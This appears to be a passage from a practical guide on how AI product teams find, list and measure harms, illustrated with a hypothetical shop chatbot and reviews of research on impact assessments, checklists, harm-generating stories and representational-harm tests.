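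Two participants' stories show how much a person's job affects which harm they see. The content manager described AI suggesting a blog article on how to clean a microwave's filter, although such filters are disposable. She worried that readers would stop trusting the brand. AI had given a machine learning engineer an incorrect Linux command that could have done serious damage, and he saw the problem as accuracy. Both cases involved bad instructions, but the two participants would probably have written down different harms and suggested different safeguards.

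The difference between jobs was sharpest for fraud. Of 35 quotations that explicitly dealt with abuse and fraud, 27 came from policy workers. But there were only three policy analysts, so a few talkative people could account for most of the difference. The paper is also inconsistent about some participants' jobs. It lists one person as a machine learning engineer, but attributes one of that person's quotations to a communications worker. The researchers did not set out to compare roles systematically. Their study is good evidence that people in different jobs notice different hazards, but it doesn't establish how large the differences are.

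Even small differences can create a practical problem. Engineers usually run the tests, so a hazard that only a policy analyst worries about may never be tested for. Asking the analyst does little good unless someone who can examine the concern also hears about it.

### How participants filled the gaps in guidance

Participants were under pressure to adopt generative AI, and many had little to guide them. A content strategist started a new job and found colleagues using ChatGPT to write website copy without guidelines. A public relations worker wanted a company policy on putting campaign material into ChatGPT because they feared OpenAI would train its models on it, but the company had none. Existing policies were hard to keep up to date. One policy analyst had been rewriting processes almost weekly, and an engineer pointed out that guidelines for one version of a model may not apply to the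 next.

People filled these gaps by drawing on several kinds of experience at once. Engineers were wary users themselves, and as developers they also felt responsible for making answers more accurate. Policy analysts thought mostly about what other people would do with the technology. A UX worker whose superiors favored humanlike features cited company research that had found little user demand for humanlike output. Citing research is the most useful of these approaches for a product team, because colleagues can check findings much more easily than a feeling.

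When people improvise like this, two of them can answer the same question differently without finding out. The shop's designer might remove apologies from the help page while a colleague adds them to the returns page, each for sensible reasons.

The data also predate today's products. Participants talked about ChatGPT and Bard (since renamed Gemini), and mainly discussed chatbots and generated text and images. They did not discuss AI agents, which use tools and take several steps by themselves towards a goal. If the shop's bot can issue refunds as well as explain them, its actions can harm customers even if its replies do not. The six hazards are a reasonable start for a list, but teams shouldn't treat them as complete.

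### What people notice and what they overlook

The policy analysts' insight into scams is a good example of positional knowledge. They handled fraud themselves, so they realised that the traditional advice had stopped working, which somebody who only read that advice would have had no reason to suspect. They had also seen ready-made hacking tools and phone apps for editing PDFs lead to new kinds of fraud, so they expected that anything that made forgery easier would bring more of it.

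People know much less about harm to those they never deal with. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined two public databases of AI incidents and kept the 499 cases in which generative AI was at fault. For each case, two researchers recorded who was harmed, the kind of harm and what had gone wrong. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Companies lost money to deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) of their executives, people found that someone had made pornographic images of them, and magazine editors received so many AI-written submissions that they closed their online portals.

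The researchers found failures in how people used the system in 301 cases, including malicious use in 198. They found failures in development and evaluation, such as hallucinations and weak safety features, in 118 cases. A team that tests only whether its model gives correct answers will therefore miss many of the ways generative AI has hurt people.

At the shop, the bot could harm people such as a courier it wrongly blames for a late parcel, a small seller whose product it describes incorrectly, or a gift recipient whose address it reveals to the sender. They can be harmed without ever using the chat, so a test with customers would not include them.

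There are several reasons not to apply the overall finding directly to a shop's chatbot:

- The databases contain what people report. Deepfakes attract attention, while slow harms, such as customers losing the habit of checking what they read, seldom appear as single events and may well fall on users.
- When an incident involved more than two kinds of harm, the researchers kept the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by how large the affected group was. This probably favoured harm to society over harm to a single user.
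- The shop's bot only produces text. Hallucination was a common failure in text systems, and it was also the failure that most often hurt users. Malicious use was the leading failure for images, audio and video.

An earlier analysis of 639 incidents, covering AI of all kinds, found instead that the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference in findings to a real difference between generative and older AI. That is plausible, but the earlier researchers used language models to classify incidents, whereas Li and colleagues did it by hand, so the methods may explain part of the gap. The shop therefore can't conclude that most people harmed by its chatbot will be strangers, but a list that includes only customers is probably incomplete.

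### How this knowledge spreads and disappears

In *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024), 16 practitioners and 24 people who had created training for practitioners described how they learned about responsible AI. Some used what they had learned in earlier jobs, for example in medical ethics or in protecting a city government's data. Many searched for material on their own, which works badly for beginners because they may not know what to search for. One educator noted that a new colleague might look for "fairness" or "human-centered ML" and miss everything the company had filed under "responsible AI". On social media, what people learned depended heavily on whom they followed.

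They also learned from one another, through chats with coworkers, reading groups, newsletters and communities of practice, where people who do similar work meet to compare experiences. One product manager first thought about responsible AI when a relative joined other artists in protesting that developers had trained an image app on their work without consent. The manager learned about this harm to people outside the user base only because a relative was among them.

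Later work supports the importance of such contact. For *The Conduit by which Change Happens* (2025), Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio held workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry. They found that practitioners learn from each other while reflecting on possible impacts and working out together what a principle means in practice. Existing training is poorly suited to this kind of learning. The shop's designer may learn from a short video that bias exists, but can't use the video to ask questions about the apology.

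Learning from colleagues also has drawbacks. People who choose mentors with similar values may pass on the current way of doing things, and one educator mentioned team leads who shut everyone down. Practitioners who learn from customers may hear mostly about the problems of the largest or highest-paying ones. Talking more with the same people won't necessarily reveal which groups are missing.

When knowledge spreads mainly through people, a company can lose it when they leave. In the older interviews by Rakova and colleagues, 11 of 26 practitioners volunteered time for responsible AI outside their official jobs, so a company could lose expertise that wasn't in anyone's job description. Dedicated posts have since become more common, but Deng and colleagues report that jobs in design, user research and policy are often insecure where they exist at all. Some educators told Madaio and colleagues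 that their companies had moved tutorial teams elsewhere or laid people off.

Documentation can save part of this knowledge. Studies from 2018 to 2022 often found that missing records kept knowledge from passing between teams. Companies now document more, although it is often unclear who is responsible for it. At the shop, a note saying that customers treat answers about refunds as promises will still be useful after the support agent has left. Her sense of when a customer is about to give up will probably be lost unless she has gone through real chats with a colleague. Madaio and colleagues did not measure how many harms a team overlooks after someone leaves, so the size of this loss is unknown.

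### Making the list

The following procedure draws on these findings, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Describe one feature with sample replies, so that everyone is judging the same thing. "The bot says sorry when a customer corrects it" is clear enough, while "a friendly bot" isn't.
2. Ask each role separately before the group meets. Include support staff and anyone who deals with fraud, and ask who could misuse the feature and against whom.
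3. Write down the source of every concern. Did the person see it happen, experience it as a user, hear about it from a colleague, read about it or imagine it?
4. Next to each harm, write who would suffer it and whether anyone in the room knows such people well. Add affected groups for which nobody has thought of a harm yet.
5. Consult the groups that nobody knows, or someone who works with them.

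The focus groups give the second step some support. The mixed session drifted to subjects such as regulation outside the United States, while the single-role sessions stayed closer to people's work. There was only one mixed session, and it came first, so inexperience may have played a part. Asking people separately also prevents a senior colleague from setting the direction before the others have spoken. The group still needs to meet afterwards to find shared concerns, such as when the designer and the fraud analyst are worried about the same sentence.

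Recording the source does not mean throwing out the harms that people only imagined. It tells the team what to do next. If the support agent has seen something happen, she can describe a case, whereas an imagined harm needs a conversation with someone who would know. After these steps, part of the shop's list might look like this:

| Concern | Source | Who would be harmed | Who in the room knows them? |
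|---|---|---|---|
| A polite wrong answer costs a customer a refund | Support agent, from similar cases with standard replies | Customers | Support agent |
| Scammers copy the bot's apologies in fake refund messages | Fraud analyst, from past cases | Customers, and people who have never used the shop | Fraud analyst, in part |
| The bot apologises for a late parcel by blaming the courier | Engineer's guess | Couriers | Nobody |
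| Someone takes "sorry" as a promise to pay | Designer's guess | Customers who are still learning English | Nobody |

The last two rows call for consultation, which is often difficult. Deng and colleagues report that outside experts are expensive and short of time, and that companies struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because of limits on collecting demographic data. Managers may also be reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders. Companies that involve users usually do so late, through UX researchers or customer support, and few of these channels were designed to identify harms.

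The shop can start small. It could pay a few couriers to read printed sample replies, which reveal nothing about the system behind them, and ask an English teacher how learners would understand the apology. The teacher is a useful substitute, but also knows only what their role lets them see, and may not know how learners behave when they are angry about a refund. If the shop can't reach a group at all, it should leave the question open on the list rather than guess.

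### Signs that the list has gaps

The easiest warning sign to check for is that every listed harm falls on a user. This usually means the team pictured someone typing into the chat window and considered no one else. Rereading the list with couriers, sellers, bystanders and the shop's own staff in mind should add at least one harm.

The team can also find problems with the list by checking where the concerns came from. If engineers supplied nearly all of them, the list will probably focus on accuracy and include little about fraud. If most came from the news, it may contain dramatic harms that have little to do with refunds. If someone immediately says there are no concerns, the team has learned very little about the product and should ask again, using a sample chat or an example of an unlikely victim.

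Some gaps only become visible after release. Suppose the first serious complaint comes from a seller, and the team's list doesn't mention sellers. The team should add the harm and find out why it missed sellers. Perhaps nobody asked the colleague who deals with them, or that colleague had left.

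## Using checklists and impact assessments that do not quite fit

The shop team's list still has gaps, especially where nobody knew the people who might be harmed. Published aids can fill some of these gaps because they draw on what people learned from other products. But most are meant for any AI system, so the team has to work out how they apply to a help-page chatbot that apologizes. The table shows the four main kinds of aid. Its last column is a rule of thumb, not a research finding.

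| Aid | How a team uses it | When it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Harm taxonomy | Goes through a list of harm types and looks for examples in its own product | The team's list is short, or all its harms are of one type |
| Checklist | Works through tasks for each stage of development and marks which ones it has done | People know roughly what to do but skip steps |
| Impact assessment form | Answers questions about the system, who it affects, its possible harms and its safeguards | Several people need the same account of the product, or someone has to review it |
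| Harm-generating tool | Describes the product to a language model, which produces examples of harm for people to judge | The team has run out of ideas, or thinks it has no problem |

EU data protection law requires an impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk. According to *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), the AI Act also requires such assessments from companies that use certain high-risk systems, and adds a separate assessment of fundamental rights. If the shop has already completed one of these assessments for its tool that sorts job applications, it can reuse some of the answers.

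### Translating a taxonomy

A well-known taxonomy by the researcher Kate Crawford separates harms of allocation, which unfairly deny people resources or opportunities, from harms of representation, which stereotype or demean them. Other researchers later added worse service for some groups, damage to relationships between people, and large-scale effects on society. A separate taxonomy for language models includes misinformation, malicious use, and harms from the way people interact with software. A polite wrong answer about refunds easily fits the language-model taxonomy but hardly fits Crawford's two types, so it matters which taxonomy the shop picks.

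*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) describes a large audio-streaming company that trained its product teams with Crawford's taxonomy. Teams used it to find harms. For example, one feature compiled an artist's work only if the artist had released enough tracks, which disadvantaged newcomers. Listeners in new markets also got less relevant recommendations because the company had little data about them. But the harms did not fit neatly into any published taxonomy, and even after training, the academic terms often seemed too vague or broad to get teams to test or fix anything.

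The shop can avoid some of this by writing one sentence about its own product for each type of harm, specific enough for an engineer to look into. For example, "worse service for some groups" might become "customers who are still learning English get more wrong answers about refunds".

### What 107 completed forms revealed

The streaming company introduced central requirements for its algorithms in 2021. It wrote policy documents, trained staff and gave each product team a trained representative. The representative helped the team complete an impact assessment form and reviewed the answers. The form had more than two dozen questions. Teams had to describe realistic worst cases, say where performance might vary, and report whether they had measured unequal outcomes. They could also list obstacles to testing and the outside help they wanted. The representative then turned the answers into a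 work plan.

Ashar and colleagues analysed 107 of these assessments, which covered recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems, some of which did not use AI. They also interviewed eight engineers, product leaders and staff who liaised with the central team. They sorted the difficulties into three groups.

Teams faced technical and methodological difficulties because they were unsure how to evaluate fairness, what to compare their results with and how bad a result had to be before they should act. Long-term effects were hard to measure. Some systems also had to respond within a tenth of a second, which limited the analyses teams could run.

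The way large companies build software caused difficulties with infrastructure and operations. After reorganisations, teams had inherited old systems that they did not fully understand. Test data was missing or of doubtful quality. When one team's system supplied data to another's, it was often unclear who had to fix a problem. The shop could easily have the same difficulty if its bot takes the refund rules from a database that another team maintains. If the rules are out of date, the bot will mislead customers, but the bot's team can't make the other team fix the database first.

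The third group concerned resources and priorities. Teams lacked the time and engineers to run the recommended tests, and they had to weigh work they had identified themselves against other commitments.

Many teams therefore wanted help with the work that came after filling in the form. They asked for examples of colleagues who had done this work well, including how long it took, as well as step-by-step guides, thresholds and dashboards. Some wanted a researcher to join them, while others preferred a central team they could consult.

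According to the paper, the assessments led to projects that improved recommendations and search, to additional safety mechanisms, and to teams cutting their data use further than privacy rules required. This is encouraging, since few studies report any change to a product. However, the researchers apparently worked for the company, they do not say how many of the 107 assessments led to a change, and they had no comparison group of similar teams that did not use the form. They also acknowledge that assessments do not always produce momentum, solutions or visible results.

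### Vague questions and thin descriptions

The streaming teams knew their products, but Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, studied what happens when people complete a form for a product that is still an idea. In an 80-minute online class, 38 students played machine learning scientists, product managers and user representatives at an imaginary company. Each team received a one-paragraph description of a realistic video chatbot, either for general use or for screening job applicants, and then completed an impact assessment form published by the US Chief Information Officers Council, the Treasury Board of Canada or Microsoft.

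The content of the form influenced which harms students considered most important. After the exercise, five students who had used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody who had used another form did. Only the US form had a question about children, and several of its users became worried about children. This prompting is useful, but it means a team may overlook whatever its form leaves out. The shop should probably add a question of its own, such as "Could the bot's manner make a customer believe a wrong answer?"

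Students also found many questions vague. One pointed out that judgements about safety, reliability and intelligibility could vary a lot depending on who completed the form and when. Yes-or-no questions kept answers short but hid important differences. The Canadian form calculates a score that determines which safeguards are necessary, but students could not see how their answers affected the score. One student also noticed that many of the form's questions about safeguards covered only whether a procedure existed, not what it should involve, so the shop could truthfully answer that it has a complaints procedure even if nobody reads the complaints.

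The product descriptions were also too thin to answer questions about data or the intended use, so teams made assumptions. This was worse for the general-purpose chatbot, because its users would decide what to do with it. Johnson and Heidari had deliberately given the students about as much detail as a real team has when it starts discussing an idea, so a real team that completes a form early will probably face the same difficulty. If it waits until it knows the answers, changing the product will be harder. The sensible compromise is to complete the form twice. In the first version, the shop can write "not known yet" next to a question about the bot's data, with the name of the person who will find out.

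Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent, and their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. These changes are weak evidence that forms work, because there was no group without a form and any discussion of the product might have had the same effect. The differences between forms are more convincing because the groups can be compared with one another. Still, the numbers are small, and students know less about a product than the people who build it.

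### Adapting a checklist

A completed checklist may show that a surgical team has done enough, but nobody can list in advance all the steps that every AI product needs. General checklists therefore tend to come with advice to customise them, usually without explaining how or who should do it. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied customisation with 13 practitioners from seven organisations, using a fairness checklist that the researchers had helped develop. They describe customisation as "articulation work", a sociological term for the planning, coordination and persuasion that allow other work to happen.

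The table shows how the shop might adapt four items from that checklist, here in paraphrase.

| General item | The shop's version | Owner | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider everyone the system may affect, directly or indirectly | List who could be hurt if the bot apologises and then gets the facts wrong, including couriers and sellers | Designer | Design document |
| Define the data needed to develop the system | Dropped, because a supplier trains the model; reconsider if the shop trains it further on its own chats | Engineer | Note in the checklist |
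| Test with a varied group of people, even if the system meets its fairness criteria | Ask ten customers, including some who are still learning English, what the shop has promised in three sample replies | User researcher | Task in the release plan |
| Reduce any harm found; if that is impossible, document why and consider stopping | If readers take "sorry" as a promise to pay, change the wording or remove the apology | Product manager | Launch approval |

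Rewording takes the most thought, and people in different roles should do it together. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, a data scientist described working with user researchers to write a glossary that explained fairness measures through healthcare situations. The work made data scientists more aware of how their model might harm users. If a responsible AI specialist adapts the whole checklist alone, the team saves time but misses this discussion.

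Every item also needs an owner. Madaio and colleagues found tensions over ownership, which they connect to larger problems of accountability. It helps to name both who does the task and who can accept the result. At the shop, the user researcher can run the reading test, but the product manager has to decide whether a bad result delays the launch.

The team should then add the items to the tools it already uses, because a separate document is easy to forget. A task in the release plan, for example, stays visible until someone closes it. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners have recently begun to build checklist items into their existing tools, which practitioners in earlier studies seldom did.

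Dropping an item is reasonable if the team gives a clear reason. "Not applicable" isn't enough, because the next reader can't tell whether the team thought about the item or skipped it. Colleagues can also use a reason such as "a supplier trains the model" to judge when to bring the item back. Teams need the same care when they copy a version adapted for another product. Madaio and colleagues mention a team that modified a data documentation template for one dataset, then reused it for a second dataset that the team believed was similar. The template lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the second dataset.

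All this takes time, and the researchers found that colleagues and employers undervalue this work. A manager who gives a team a checklist without time to adapt it has underestimated the work involved.

### Giving reviewers something they can assess

Even a well-adapted form doesn't help a designer who can't understand the engineer's answers. Suppose the shop's engineer writes that the bot "uses retrieval with a similarity threshold of 0.7". This means the bot searches the help pages for relevant text before it answers, and the threshold sets how closely a page must match the question. If the threshold is too low, the bot may answer a question about damaged goods from a page about late parcels. The designer could easily see the harm in such an answer, but couldn't foresee it from the engineer's description.

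Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI LEGO*, describe a knowledge handoff problem between technical and other staff. They held hour-long design sessions with eight practitioners: four AI developers, two product managers and two designers. Five said communication between the two groups was inefficient. All eight thought someone technical should write the first development plan, because others may misjudge what is feasible. One said their product manager often overestimated the model. But the people who write the plan may struggle to explain it. The participants' usual tools, such as Jira and Google Docs, either had no place for discussing harm or took a long time to set up for it. Half of the participants thought extra meetings to learn each other's language were impractical or unnecessary.

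All eight preferred a stage-by-stage plan, so Wu and colleagues built a web tool around paired prompts. For the data stage, the developer describes where the data comes from and how the team prepares it, and the reviewer looks for bias, privacy problems and other concerns. For the testing stage, the developer explains how the team will measure performance, and the reviewer considers whether those measures are enough to call the product a success. Reviewers can also invent people the product might affect, and a language model simulates their concerns.

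The researchers tested the tool with 18 other practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developers wrote plans for products based on real AI incidents, and the product managers and designers looked for harms in them. With the full tool, they found an average of 5.6 harms, compared with 1.9 when they used Google Docs and a published table for harm modelling. Two of the researchers, who did not know which tool had been used to find each harm, judged the additional harms somewhat more likely to occur but no more severe.

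This is a large difference, but it can't be attributed to the prompts alone because the full tool combines them with the simulated people. The teammates were also strangers who worked in separate sessions and exchanged documents without discussing them. An ordinary conversation might have solved part of the problem. The shop can try the easiest part of the idea without the software. For each technical choice, the engineer adds a sentence that begins "A customer would notice this when...", and the designer says whether it is clear enough to assess.

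### Stories for people who see no problem

The people in these studies were trying to find harms, but tools that provide examples of harm may also help people who think there are none. Some of these tools use a language model to invent examples for a particular product, while others search for news reports about similar products. Nahar and colleagues' story about a neglected lift came from such a tool. They call their examples "sticky stories" because they are meant to be memorable.

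The system starts from a description of the product and a set of harm types. It lists people the product might affect, including unlikely ones. For a film recommender, the unlikely ones might include producers whose income depends on whether viewers see their films. The system writes a story for each combination of person and harm, then rewrites the stories to make them less predictable, selects unusual ones, adds concrete detail and keeps the two most severe.

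To test the stories, the researchers needed people who would not volunteer for a study of responsible AI, so they advertised the study as one about evaluating machine learning. They received 291 responses, chose 31 people and lost the data of two to a software fault. The remaining 29 looked for harms in their own projects, using two sections of Microsoft's form. Everyone completed the first section without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each person either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones, which a language model had written from a single simple instruction.

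| Average per person | Ordinary-story group | Sticky-story group |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first section, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second section, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm in first section | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories added in second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

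With stories, the sticky-story group spent twice as long on the task as the other group. The tenfold difference mentioned earlier appears in the introduction, but the paper's results do not support it. Some of the extra time went into reading. Participants could request more than two stories, and one spent 31 minutes on five.

The number of new categories is better evidence, but it also makes the effect look larger than it is, because the sticky-story group had found fewer categories at first and had more left to add. Over both sections, its members found about 2.2 categories each, compared with about 1.5 in the other group. That is still a worthwhile gain from two short stories. The few participants who were already committed to responsible AI seemed to benefit little.

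In a separate check, a language model rated 89% of sticky stories as relevant, compared with 98% of ordinary ones, and the researchers found some sticky stories overly dramatic. The system is designed to select severe cases, so a team should not use the stories to estimate how likely a harm is. The shop might instead read a story about a customer who loses a month's rent over a misunderstood apology, then ask the support agent whether anything similar has happened.

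### Box-ticking, or permission to talk

Many researchers worry that forms encourage people to do the minimum. Nahar and colleagues saw this at the organisation they observed. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the one on data sources, which she needed for her own task. Another team filled in its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. The governance team's coaching had not prevented this. Deng and colleagues found similar concerns in recent studies of documentation.

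Defenders of forms reply that without them there may be no discussion at all. Wu and colleagues cite Madaio and others, who designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners and found that it could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of people who raise concerns. This is plausible. A junior designer who asks whether the bot might mislead customers may seem to be holding up the launch, but if the question is on the form, asking it is part of her job. Madaio and colleagues add that adapting a checklist can give a team a shared language for fairness.

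The two sides probably disagree partly because they studied different people. People who help researchers design or adapt a checklist tend to care about the subject, while the data scientists in the observed meetings had little interest in it. A form can help people who already care to be heard, but it won't make the others curious. It also creates less time than its defenders hope. At the streaming company, teams struggled to act on problems they had identified, especially before responsibility work became one of the organisation's official priorities. A form can give people permission to raise a harm, but someone who controls the schedule has to give them time to deal with it.

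A team can usually tell from the completed form which of these has happened. It is a bad sign if the form is dated after the last design decision, if whole sections are blank without a reason, or if it led to no tasks. Generic text is another bad sign. The shop's team has not assessed its chatbot if every answer still makes sense when "help-page chatbot" is replaced with "shoe recommender".

The form tends to look less tidy when people have really discussed the product. An answer changes between drafts, two colleagues disagree in the comments, or an open question has a name and a date next to it. The clearest sign of real discussion is that the team changed the bot's wording because of something on the form. Length is a poor guide because two specific lines may be enough for a small change, and a language model can fill ten pages with general statements.

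### Whether the tools change products

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications about 27 such tools, including software, workshop guides and documentation templates. Most of the evaluations dealt with usability, meaning how easily people can use a tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using the tool causes the change it is meant to bring about. A form that the shop's designer can complete without help is usable, but it is effective only if fewer customers lose money than would have done without it.

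A tool can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Berman and colleagues point out that many tools are meant to interrupt the usual workflow, yet researchers often judge them by how smoothly they fit into it. Many evaluations also had people use a tool alone, so they could not show whether a manager would later act on the findings. Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety and searched for them in late 2022, so the proportion may be different now. But controlled experiments were still rare in the later review by Deng and colleagues.

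More recent tests, including the two comparisons by Wu and Nahar and their colleagues, are better designed. *Privy* (2025) describes a study in which 24 practitioners wrote privacy impact assessments with either a language-model tool or a plain template. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which one the writers had used, which is fairer than letting a tool's developers judge the results. But all three studies mainly measure what people write down during a session, and a longer or better list of harms only protects people if a team acts on it.

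Nahar and colleagues also wrote to 25 of their participants two months later, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as checking training data more strictly or collecting data from a more diverse group of people, while the three who had read ordinary stories reported little or nothing. Because these are self-reports from the small minority who chose to answer, they justify a larger study but are not evidence that the stories make products safer.

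Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education research, which has long tested new methods in schools that differ and keep changing. A company with many product teams could introduce a form in half of them at first, then compare what each half changed before release and what customers complained about afterwards. The shop has too few teams for that, but it can record every change it makes because of its form. If it has recorded none after several releases, it should try a different form or spend the time talking to customers.

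## Measuring a harm when there is no agreed test

A completed checklist shows the shop's team which harms to worry about, but not how often they happen. To find that out, the team needs a test, and most harms on its list have no agreed test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, says that consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge".

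Suppose the shop has now connected its chatbot to the order system, making it an AI agent that looks up parcels, changes addresses and issues refunds in about 50,000 conversations a month. The team now also worries that the agent might show one customer another customer's data, and that it might talk down to older customers. These worries need different tests because whether data leaked is mostly a question of fact, but deciding whether a reply is condescending mostly takes judgement.

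### From a worry to a number

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators of generative AI should borrow methods from the social sciences, which have long measured things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology. Their main advice is to define a harm before deciding how to measure it. If the definition is settled openly first, a courier or a customer can debate what "demeaning" means, which they probably couldn't do if the definition appeared only in a scoring script.

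Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. They choose the groups, such as women or people over 40, and start from a published definition that covers dehumanising or offensive associations. This is still too vague to count, so they look in earlier research for specific patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The measurement is the number of times these patterns occur. The shop could go through the same steps like this:

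| Step | Another customer's data | Talking down to older customers |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm | The agent reveals personal data about anyone except the logged-in customer | The agent treats an older customer as less capable than a younger one with the same question |
| Choose observable signs | A name, address or order that belongs to another account | Advice to ask a relative for help; praise for managing an ordinary task |
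| Build test cases | Conversations on test accounts, in the same mix of requests that real customers make | Pairs of identical questions, except that one mentions the customer is 70 |
| Label the outputs | Software compares each reply with the account records, and a person checks unclear cases | Two people label each reply without seeing the question |
| Estimate a rate | Share of conversations with a disclosure | Share of replies with at least one sign, for each version of the question |
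| State what the tests left out | Customers who share an address; languages other than English | Customers whose age the agent guesses from their writing |

Wallach and colleagues suggest considering what different labellers know. Sociolinguists are good at spotting language patterns, members of the affected group know what it is like to experience the harm, and crowdworkers are cheapest but may need more training. All of them need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot round to find ambiguities in the guidelines.

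The team should also check that it has measured the right thing. Someone from the group may notice a sign the team missed, such as the agent calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Comparing the results with a measure of something else, such as general rudeness, also helps. If the agent's "talking down" score rises and falls with its rudeness, the team may have measured only rudeness. This advice comes from established practice in other fields, and Wallach and colleagues did not test whether product teams that follow it find more harm.

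Once the team has a rate, it can multiply it by the number of conversations to estimate the number of cases. At about 50,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 50 cases. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but had a non-refusal rate of 14.14%. A team that chooses its definition after seeing such figures can make either model look better.

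### Why ready-made tests did not fit

Writing a test takes time, so a team may want to borrow one. Researchers have published many tests for representational harms, the stereotyping and demeaning portrayals in Crawford's taxonomy. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) reports on interviews with 12 practitioners who measure these harms in language-model systems. A 2025 follow-up by Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, analyses the interviews in more detail.

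The interviews took place between June and August 2024 and lasted an hour each. Seven participants worked in research, two in applied science, two in engineering and one as a consultant. Six were at large technology companies, three at AI start-ups, two at large companies in other industries and one at a non-profit. They worked on search engines, chatbots and tools for moderating content. They knew of many public tests, but no more than two participants used the same one, and five could not use any. The counts below come from the 2024 paper and most of the examples from the follow-up.

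| Reason | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The test may not measure what people think it does | 11 of 12 | Many samples in a dataset for gender bias merely contained gendered words |
| It does not suit the product | 11 of 12 | Tests based on casual chat were no use for a workplace tool |
| The model may have seen the test during training | 6 of 12 | A high score could simply reflect memory |
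| The company needs specific assurances | 4 of 12 | A start-up wanted "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything" |
| Licences or security rules forbid it | 3 of 12 | Customer data could not go to an outside tool |

Many participants therefore wrote their own tests, often from company data. Some found a suitable public benchmark but used it only as inspiration for an internal one, so that no model could have trained on the questions. Internal tests fit the product better, but outsiders have trouble interpreting or comparing the results. Even a public test's score may mean little by itself. One researcher said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. Harvey and colleagues recommend that people who publish tests include typical scores, explain what high and low scores mean, and build the tests from separate parts that others can replace.

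The interviewers had a list of seven qualities of a good test and asked about any that a participant had not mentioned. So the two counts of 11 show that practitioners recognise these problems when asked, which is weaker evidence than if they had raised them unprompted. The researchers later recoded the transcripts, and the follow-up attributes both concerns to all 12 participants. Recruitment was also difficult, with cold emails to 73 people leading to one interview. Harvey and colleagues think their participants were probably more likely than others to have had trouble with public tests, and they do not estimate how common the trouble is.

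The difficulty isn't limited to language models. In an older study, *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, 33 practitioners from ten teams had trouble choosing measures, demographic groups and datasets for comparing a system's performance across groups. NIST has since begun work on some of these problems. In 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, although the programme starts with image analysis, according to Bordoloi's *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (2026). That August it published a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with one-size-fits-all tests. The shop could use the method to organise its work, but would still have to write the questions about older customers.

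### What suppliers and outsiders measure

The shop gets its model from a supplier, which may already have tested it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Each report received a score for each subject, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly).

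Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. Only 8.06% of developers' release reports mentioned working conditions, which outsiders can hardly investigate without the company's help. Reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. In September 2025 the researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

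The gap between the two averages probably exaggerates the difference in effort. The researchers searched for third-party sources by subject, so they mostly found people who had evaluated that subject, whereas a developer's report scored zero for everything it left out. The 0.77 figure is also puzzling, because the paper gives the same figure for academic developers' release reports and lower figures for every other sector. It may include reports that developers published later. More importantly, a detailed report of a bad test can score well, because the scores measure how much detail a report contains.

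The shop should still ask its supplier for results on bias, and look for independent ones. Neither will help much with the data leak. Privacy tests of a model mainly look for personal information it has memorised from its training data, while the shop's leak would come through the model's connection to the order system, which only the shop can test.

### When two labellers disagree

Suppose two colleagues label 100 of the agent's replies to older customers as harmful or harmless:

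| | B says harmful | B says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says harmful** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A says harmless** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

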